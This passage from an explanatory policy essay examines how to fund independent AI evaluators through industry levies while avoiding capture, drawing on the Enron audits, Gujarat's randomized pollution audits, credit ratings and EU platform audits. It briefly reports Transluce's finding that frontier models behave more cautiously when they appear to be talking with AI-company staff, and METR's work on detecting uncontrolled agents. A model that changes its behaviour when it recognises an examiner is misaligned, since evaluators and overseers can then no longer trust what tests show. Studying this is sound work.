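# Funding independent AI evaluators from industry levies without capture

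## Who pays AI evaluators now, and what capture means

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's systems or checks its claims about their safety. The evaluators that draw the most attention examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of late 2026, these evaluators rely on donations, fees from the companies they examine, free use of those companies' models and, in a few cases, government budgets. Donors can lose interest, and a company that hires its own examiner has a reason to prefer a lenient one. A levy, which is a compulsory charge on all firms in an industry for a stated purpose, could give evaluators a steadier income. It would also create a risk of capture, in which those who pay for oversight come to control it, as has sometimes happened in other industries.

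### What evaluators do

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. An agent here is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. METR began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. It now also studies whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it investigates incidents.

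Other evaluators ask narrower questions. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, tested whether frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. The models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. This matters for every other test, because a model that recognises its examiner may not behave as it ordinarily would. Commercial firms also work in the field, including the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

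*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader role for auditors. They would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. This could include a model's internals, records of how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

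The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits. The authors nonetheless criticize current practice. They report that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that when a developer shares more, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

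### Where the money comes from

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organiser TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and several pooled philanthropic funds. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

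That last rule is stricter than METR's earlier position. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum post, METR's founder said the organisation was open to gifts from individual employees, so long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The founder conceded in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and linked recruitment to fundraising because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Frontier developers thus affect an evaluator's budget even when they contribute nothing to it, because they compete for the same staff.

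The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) gives a rough idea of the cost. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote audits and work on standards for them, but it does not conduct any. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, to cover 14 staff for two years. The full goal comes to about $464,000 per person per year, without any testing of models. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that also writes standards for AI systems. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies, some of which METR would have to decline. AVERI's looser policy is easier to defend in a think tank than it would be in an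 auditor.

Philanthropy can supply large sums, often from very few donors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and trends, lists on its *Funders* page two general support grants from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving: $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. An evaluator with grants this large can depend heavily on one funder's opinion of its work. The grants show what donors will spend on independent measurement, but they are little help in estimating the price of a safety audit.

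Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has taken the opposite course from METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy of generally asking clients to pay fair market value until the field matures enough for other mechanisms. Four rules limit the risk of capture. Apollo declines work if its pay depends on the outcome, and it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation, and Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These rules are sensible for a single contract, but they do less to protect Apollo from pressure over future work, since a developer that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator next time without breaking any of them.

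The easiest payment to overlook is free use of models. Developers charge for access by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and extensive testing uses a great many tokens. METR acknowledges "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Without them, METR would need to raise more money or do less testing. Donors can cover such costs instead, as Coefficient Giving did when it gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its compute budget in July 2026. Regulators can also make free access less of a favour from developers. Kahn notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access.

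Public money pays for the UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government. It grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Public money also reaches evaluators outside government. METR counts the institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

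### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The accord adds a new source of demand for independent evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models through internal controls and have an internal team check those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator is then to assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

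The September text gave no dates, but on 3 December the administration met the companies and published some. According to the White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reproduces from Reuters, each company agreed to set up its own safety team and to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. The companies must set minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards for what is being audited.

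The commitments' only wording on who selects and pays the auditor is that companies will "hire" one. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor and, unless it makes other arrangements, pay the bill, which is the auditee-pays model. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reports that the accord names no auditors and has no legal force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced means of enforcement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps may one day become law.

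The sharpest complaint about these terms comes from Desai (2026), who heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, she objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Stricter rules on qualifications would benefit her firm commercially, but the accord does leave these points undefined, and six companies are due to choose their auditors before anyone has settled them.

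### What capture means

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The state can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors and hold up prices. These benefits are large and only a few firms share them, so each firm has good reason to spend money pursuing them. The cost is spread over millions of people, each of whom loses too little to follow the matter closely. Politicians need votes and funds, which the industry can help supply. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits and occupational licensing.

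A favourable report from an AI evaluator may be worth a lot to a developer whose customers, insurers and investors want reassurance, even though the evaluator cannot fix prices or bar a competitor. Stigler's imbalance applies here too, because a handful of developers care intensely about each report, while the public that bears the risk is large and mostly inattentive.

Stigler's theory makes capture look nearly universal, so it gives little help in telling a captured body from one that merely agrees with the industry on some point. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss addressed this problem in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as a result or process in which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Under this definition,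 a single bad decision, an honest error or a shortage of staff is not capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished, or if both it and the agency were replaced. For evaluators, the boundary depends largely on how readers use a report. An audit that misses some risks but uncovers others is worth having. But if a developer's customers take a lenient audit as proof of safety and become less careful, they might have been better off without it. Desai describes a mild version of this, in which an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and customers mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement.

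Under the book's standard of proof, anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that a company paid its evaluator establishes a motive but meets none of these requirements. Even the first is hard to meet in AI because, as Krywko observes, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Without one, it is difficult to establish how far a given report fell short.

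Requiring intent also leaves out what the legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter of the same book, called cultural capture. Using the financial regulators of the years before the 2008 crisis as his example, he proposed that regulators lean towards people they identify with, people whose status they respect and people in their own social networks. A regulator can come to find the industry's view of the world persuasive without anyone offering a bribe or a job. Kwak's mechanism is plausible and common in experience, but it is very hard to prove in any one case because from outside it looks much like a sincere and possibly correct judgement that the industry is right. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards had it in mind when she called a plan to seat evaluators inside AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

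Auditors' professional codes approach the problem through two kinds of independence, either of which an examiner can have without the other. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the examiner reaches a conclusion without yielding to pressures that would compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable, informed outsider to doubt the examiner's integrity.

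METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, shows that an evaluator can appear captured even when there is little evidence that its judgment was affected. Curi reported that Paul Christiano, the spouse of one lead investigator, had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the appointment is weak evidence about the investigator's state of mind, but some White House officials and AI executives already regarded the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. Funding rules mostly affect how independent an evaluator appears, since outsiders can read a contract or a list of donors. Only a comparison of findings can show whether the rules also change what evaluators find.

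### Six decisions that give a payer influence

Any paid examination involves six decisions. A payer who controls one of them may be able to sway the outcome, so payers rarely need to ask for a false result.

1. Who sets the amount. A budget that is too small limits an examination as surely as a prohibition would, and the payer need not object to any particular test.
2. Who holds the money. The holder can delay payment or attach conditions to its release. With free tokens the developer is the holder throughout, because the evaluator never has anything it could spend elsewhere.
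3. Who picks the examiner. A company that may choose can look for the evaluator with the gentlest methods. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop such shopping.
4. Who sets the question. An auditor can answer a narrow question with complete honesty and still miss the main danger. For this reason the same proposal would let auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has already selected.
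5. Who controls publication. Results that stay private cannot warn anyone outside the company. The recipient of audit reports under the White House accord is a committee of the company's own board.
6. Who can renew or end the funding. An evaluator that hopes for another year's money may soften a finding without a word from the payer. Donors hold this power as well as companies.

Present arrangements distribute these decisions quite differently.

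| Decision | Donations | Contract with the developer | Free model access | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Donor | Developer and evaluator, by negotiation | Developer | Ministers and legislature |
| Holder of the money | Evaluator, once the gift arrives | Developer, until it pays | Developer | Government department |
| Choice of examiner | Donor | Developer | Developer | Government |
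| Question | Evaluator, within any grant terms | Whatever the contract provides | Evaluator, within the access terms | Institute |
| Publication | Evaluator | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the access terms allow | Institute, within government rules |
| Renewal | Donor | Developer | Developer | Ministers and legislature |

METR pays its salaries from donations and refuses money from AI developers, but developers still give it free model access and tokens. A government institute that tests models before release may be in a similar position if it depends on developers for access.

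Industry money can reach an examiner by several routes other than a direct contract, and each changes who makes some of the six decisions. Under a levy, the state charges every firm in the industry, usually by a formula, and spends the proceeds on a stated purpose. A firm can no longer withhold its share, but a levy does not by itself determine who picks the examiner or controls what it publishes. Under a user fee, one firm pays a regulator for a particular service, such as the review of a drug application. The regulator does the examining, so the firm no longer chooses its examiner, but it is still a paying customer with an interest in fast service.

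A settlement fund comes from a lawsuit that the defendants pay to end. The settlement terms direct the money to a state or a new foundation, sometimes with conditions on its use. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 is the standard example. A pooled fund collects money from many firms in a separate body, which then selects and pays the evaluators. Of these routes, it most directly breaks the link between a company and its evaluator, provided that the companies do not run the body. Legislators can also combine the routes, for instance by using a levy to finance a pooled fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Meanwhile, the six signatories of the accord have until the end of December to hire auditors under the existing payment model.

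## What happens when the examined firm picks and pays its examiner

The signatories of the White House accord are about to choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in many other industries already do. Shareholders rely on accountants hired by the company, bond investors on ratings bought by the borrower, and some environmental regulators on pollution readings from consultants paid by the factory. Economists have found severe distortion in pollution audits and a smaller, more disputed effect in credit ratings.

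### How repeat business rewards leniency

A company usually needs an examination every year, and the later years tend to be more profitable for the examiner because they already know the business. A client that dislikes a critical report can hire another examiner. Most examinations involve judgement calls, such as whether a weakness is serious enough to report, and an examiner who wants to keep the client has a reason to decide them in the client's favour.

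Suppose an examiner makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client that could stay for five more years. Ignoring interest, keeping the client for all five years is worth $1 million. The client has a 90% chance of staying after a lenient report, but only a 40% chance after a critical one. A lenient report therefore raises the examiner's expected profit by half of $1 million, or $500,000.

The examiner must weigh this gain against the chance of being caught. If there is a 2% chance that someone exposes the lenient report, and exposure would cost $10 million in damages and lost business, the expected cost is $200,000. Leniency still comes out $300,000 ahead. Honesty pays better only if the chance of exposure is above 5%. In general, leniency pays when the value of the client, multiplied by the increase in the chance of keeping it, exceeds the cost of exposure multiplied by its probability.

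| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Expected cost of exposure | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses; 2% chance of exposure | $500,000 | $200,000 | Leniency, by $300,000 |
| Same, but the examiner has only $2 million to lose | $500,000 | $40,000 | Leniency, by $460,000 |
| Client chooses; repeat checks raise the chance to 8% | $500,000 | $800,000 | Honesty, by $300,000 |
| A third party assigns examiners at random; 2% chance | $0 | $200,000 | Honesty, by $200,000 |

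Random assignment reduces what an examiner gains from leniency, and repeat checks make leniency riskier, so either could be enough in principle. In practice, the gain rarely disappears, because an examiner may hope to sell the same client consulting work or worry that a reputation for severity will put off other clients. The second row also shows why reputation is a weaker safeguard when the examiner is small or new, as most AI evaluators are.

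An AI evaluator can face this pressure without taking any fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to a developer's future models depends on staying on good terms with it, which may discourage evaluators from publishing findings that could end that access. For an evaluator funded by donations, the threat is losing access rather than the $1 million in the example. Because there are very few frontier developers, an evaluator that loses access to one can no longer examine a large part of the field.

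### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts and overstating its profits. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. According to notes of the meeting, they thought fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. Soon afterwards Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters. Bass was an in-house accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Enron had complained about him.

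Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so risking the firm's name for one client made no sense for the firm as a whole. But Enron was a large part of the business and careers of the Houston partners who ran the account. They would gain from leniency and bear only a small part of the harm to the firm. A calculation for the whole firm, like the one above, leaves out this incentive. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if one team depends on a single developer's contract.

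Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their auditors but tried to make an auditor less likely to lose a client over a critical report. A committee of the company's independent directors now appoints the auditor, the auditor may no longer sell that client most kinds of consulting, and the lead partner must hand over to another after five years. The Act also created a national audit oversight board, which the industry must fund.

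### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on what happens when firms no longer pick and pay their examiners comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state introduced India's first scheme of environmental audits by outside firms. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board came to doubt the readings and in 2009 asked researchers for help, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials of public policy.

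Four of those economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, ran a two-year experiment with the board and published the results in 2013. Their sample was 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
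2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, whatever the readings were.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks closely.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system, to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in factory smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. A large share of the false readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

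Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. Plants also cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supported the study, also reports that the audits found many more plants over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their honesty depended a good deal on the terms of the job.

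These are very large effects for a change in how auditors get work and pay. But the treated plants got random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks all at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Back-checks alone might have produced most of the improvement, as in the third row of the table above, or random assignment might have. The fixed fee was also above the going rate for an audit, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors who could now afford to do the job properly. The accuracy bonus was added a year after the rest, which allows a comparison of the two years, but by then auditors had also had another year to learn how strict the back-checks were.

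The fall in emissions depended not only on the audit system but also on the board's power to punish a plant or close it down, which meant an honest reading had consequences. Better audits of AI developers would have less effect if nobody could act on a bad result, and the White House accord gives no public body that power.

#### What India kept of it

Gujarat adopted much of the scheme permanently. According to 3ie, the board's leadership approved rule changes in 2012 and revised its audit scheme in January 2015, citing the study. Since March 2015 a computer system has assigned auditors at random, and J-PAL notes that neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits a particular plant. Plants in certain industries must submit audits and pay a fixed price for them, so the industry still funds the audits, but a plant cannot choose its auditor.

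The national government followed in August 2025 with rules for environmental auditors across India. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes a system with random selection, a public register of auditors and a code of conduct. The commentary criticizes the rules for letting a government officer's report prevail when the officer and an auditor disagree, provided that the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. It also criticizes them for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. An officer could use the power to overrule to correct a lenient audit or to suppress a strict one, and without publication few outsiders would know which had happened.

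Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits concentrated on the riskiest sites. The Gujarat experiment tested both measures together with random selection, so a government that adopts random selection without them is relying on an effect the experiment did not measure.

### Credit ratings

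A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970 the main agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's then began to charge the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers, which makes their ratings useful to compare.

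Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P followed Moody's in charging issuers, its ratings were on average lower than Moody's. Afterwards the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the change, because both agencies rated the same bonds.

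S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring high fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. This is the pattern we would expect from the retained-client example, and it is harder to explain if S&P had simply grown more optimistic.

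S&P may have been too harsh before the switch, though, perhaps because it knew less about the companies, so the higher ratings that followed were not necessarily worse. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined the switches at both agencies and found that ratings became more accurate and more timely. The proposed reason is that issuers share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. The two findings are compatible, because an agency could become slightly too generous on average while getting better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones.

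#### Competition between agencies

When the examined firm chooses its examiner, examiners compete for that firm's approval, so competition may not discipline lenient ones. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, a third agency that took business from Moody's and S&P. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose. Those ratings also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and predicted default less accurately. The loss of accuracy makes this stronger evidence of a problem than a rise in ratings alone.

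Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed part of this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, arguing that unobserved differences between industries could affect both Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. After allowing for these differences, they found no relation between the two. Taken together, this work suggests that competition can push ratings up, but the evidence from corporate bonds doesn't show how often it does. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* provides evidence that the agency DBRS used relatively lenient ratings to win business, and that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

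Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. Investors pay Egan-Jones, a smaller rating agency. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so those investors benefit when a high-yielding bond gets a good rating. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies respond by inflating them, but argues that banning issuer payment would not by itself make ratings accurate.

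One alternative that Brundage and colleagues consider for AI is to have insurers pay the auditors. They argue that insurers have strong financial reasons to want risks measured accurately. That is true of losses they have agreed to cover, but an insurer has much less reason to pay for tests of a catastrophe that its policy excludes, or one so large that it would bankrupt the insurer anyway.

#### The rating board Congress did not create

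Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky home loans. A few banks put most of these securities together, so each bank could threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere. Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed to remove that threat. A new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made up mostly of investor representatives, would choose the agency that gave each such security its first rating. The board could choose by lottery or by a formula that accounted for past accuracy. Banks would still pay, and they could buy further ratings from anyone they liked.

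The Senate adopted the amendment in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35, but lawmakers replaced it with a compromise in negotiations with the House. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the problem and then set up an assignment system unless it judged that another approach would serve investors better.

Critics feared that investors would treat a rating from a board-appointed agency as officially approved. They also argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that the board would struggle to measure accuracy in time to reward it, since a bond can take years to default. The SEC's staff published its study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but never created the board.

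Guaranteed work could leave auditors with little reason to be accurate, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that back-checks and bonuses can give them one even when they don't compete for clients. The difficulty of measuring accuracy is more serious. Engineers can measure a factory's smoke again within weeks, while a rating on a new kind of security may look sound until the next recession.

The SEC had already tried a milder remedy, a rule that let rating agencies see the data given to a hired competitor so they could publish their own ratings. Very few did, because the work was expensive and nobody paid them for it. Giving evaluators access to AI models without funding them could likewise produce few independent evaluations.

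### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The audits cover duties such as removing illegal content, explaining recommendations and reducing risks to society. The companies also pay a separate fee towards the cost of EU supervision.

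The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee must not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential material.

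These terms largely remove the platform's control over publication, which is an improvement on most AI evaluations. They do little about renewal. An examiner could keep a valuable client for ten years, but a platform that dislikes the first report may appoint someone else for the second.

The first reports became public in late 2024. Auditors gave negative conclusions on some duties, so being hired by the platform did not guarantee a clean result. Reviews of the reports nevertheless identified two weaknesses. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left gaps where public interest was greatest. The law also uses broad terms such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often judged a platform against its own interpretation of them. This gives the platform considerable influence over what the audit tests, even if the auditor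 reports honestly.

We can't tell how lenient the reports were without repeat audits by a second team. In Gujarat, the ordinary reports gave little sign of how bad things were until someone repeated the measurements. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including EU platform audits, to draw lessons for AI. It covers who does the auditing and under what conditions, but does not measure how well each regime works.

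### The case for letting companies choose and pay

Speed is the most practical argument for letting a company choose and pay its own examiner. A company can hire an examiner in days, while public bodies often have to run a formal tender. This matters a great deal in AI, because an audit can go out of date within weeks as a company updates its models. Stein and colleagues describe auditors chosen by the examined company as flexible but inclined to be lenient so that they are chosen again, and state-appointed auditors as more independent but slower to arrange.

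However, independent assignment can also be quick, as Gujarat shows. Once the state has a register of approved auditors and a standard fee, a computer can match auditors to firms immediately. Letting developers control the speed can also weaken evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers demanding turnaround times too short for evaluators to reach confident conclusions.

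Expertise is a better argument for letting a company choose its evaluator. A company knows which evaluators understand its systems, and it may be more open with one it trusts, as Bonsall's findings on ratings suggest. A lottery could assign a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's resistance to hackers. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and a lottery among those qualified for a given test would fit that plan. The law can also require companies to share information, as the EU does with platforms, although a reluctant company can comply slowly and share only what the wording of the law requires.

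The pool of AI evaluators would be very small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Excluding evaluators with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills might leave only one or two names in a draw. Random assignment would then offer little protection until the field grew, and the system would have to rely more on back-checks.

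Concern for reputation can stop an examiner from risking its credibility for one client, since credibility is all it has to sell. Bae and colleagues' results are consistent with this. But reputation works only if somebody eventually learns whether the examiner was right. Bond investors do learn, because borrowers either repay or default. In Gujarat hardly anyone checked, and auditors could pass most of the plants that broke the limit without losing business. AI evaluation resembles bond rating for common failures that users will soon notice, but it is closer to Gujarat for rare and catastrophic ones, because a model can be dangerous for a long time before anything goes wrong.

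Legal liability is meant to penalize examiners when their failures are exposed. The penalty can be severe, as Andersen's collapse shows, but it often comes late. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle claims over ratings they had issued before the 2008 crisis. Staff who had profited from those ratings could have left long before then. Examiners may also refuse to work under stricter liability. When Dodd-Frank increased rating agencies' legal risk for ratings quoted in bond documents, the agencies withheld their consent to be quoted. Part of the bond market was about to stop functioning, so the SEC waived the requirement to include the ratings. Heavy liability could similarly drive away the few qualified AI evaluators.

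Making audits compulsory would stop developers from refusing to be audited at all. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. But a company that must have an auditor can still choose a lenient one unless somebody else makes the choice.

Back-checks could start sooner, while developers still hire their own evaluators. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. The developer would need to preserve that version and its settings, and the second team would need access that the developer could not refuse. This would work well for scored tests, such as one measuring how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but less well for judgements about whether a company's safety culture is sound, because two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

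## Setting a levy and approving the budget it funds

A levy prevents a company from withholding an evaluator's pay, but someone still has to decide how much each company owes and how much the evaluators may spend. Companies and politicians have reason to influence both decisions.

Lawmakers can fix either the levy's rate or the budget it funds. Under a fixed rate, which Britain uses for its gambling levy, the fund spends whatever comes in. Under a fixed budget, a public body approves the spending first and a formula then divides the cost among the companies. If a company leaves, the fund loses its contribution under a fixed rate, but the remaining companies cover it under a fixed budget. A fixed budget therefore gives evaluators a steadier income, but any discount for one company raises its rivals' bills, and they may challenge it in court.

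### Choosing what to charge on

The base of a levy is the quantity that determines each company's share. Ideally it would track the risk a company creates and be hard for the company to manipulate, but in AI these aims conflict. Computing power probably tracks model capability best, but often only the developer knows how much it has used. Anyone can look up a listed company's market value, but much of that value may come from advertising or chips.

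| Base | Main advantage | How a company could lower its share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts report it | Give AI away inside other products, or book sales through an affiliate |
| Market value | Investors set it in public | Stay private, so that no daily price exists |
| Capital spending | It rises with investment in data centres | Rent computing power instead of building it |
| Users | They roughly track public exposure | Pick a counting method that misses occasional users |
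| Computing power | It is closest to model capability | Under-report it, or spread training across affiliates |

How the law defines the levy's base matters as much as which base it chooses. If the levy covers only AI revenue, Google can argue that a chatbot inside its search engine earns nothing by itself. Charging all revenue leaves much less to argue about, but Google then pays for its advertising business too. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a levy of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would give companies a reason to classify new data centres as ordinary cloud capacity.

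Most levies exempt small companies, because their bills would hardly cover the cost of collection. A badly designed exemption can distort behaviour, much as Gujarat's pollution limit led to a cluster of readings just below it. Suppose a law charges 1% of total revenue to every developer with more than $500 million. A developer with $499 million pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays about $5 million and would have been better off delaying some sales. Applying the levy only to revenue above the threshold solves this, since the second developer would then owe $10,000.

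Capping any one company's bill makes the fund less dependent on that company, but if the budget is fixed, the others have to pay more. A reserve lets evaluators keep working through a late payment or a lawsuit. Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to require payment in advance and to set rules for refilling the reserve, treating unused money, giving refunds and handling a payer's insolvency. Otherwise the fund would have to negotiate these points with its largest payers during a dispute.

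### The American audit oversight board

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that writes auditing standards and inspects and disciplines audit firms. Most of its money comes from an annual "accounting support fee" on the companies whose accounts those firms audit, and brokers and dealers pay a smaller part. The audit firms pay only modest registration and annual fees, so they cannot cut off most of the board's funding by refusing to pay.

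The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the formula for listed companies:

company's bill = total charged to companies × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all payers)

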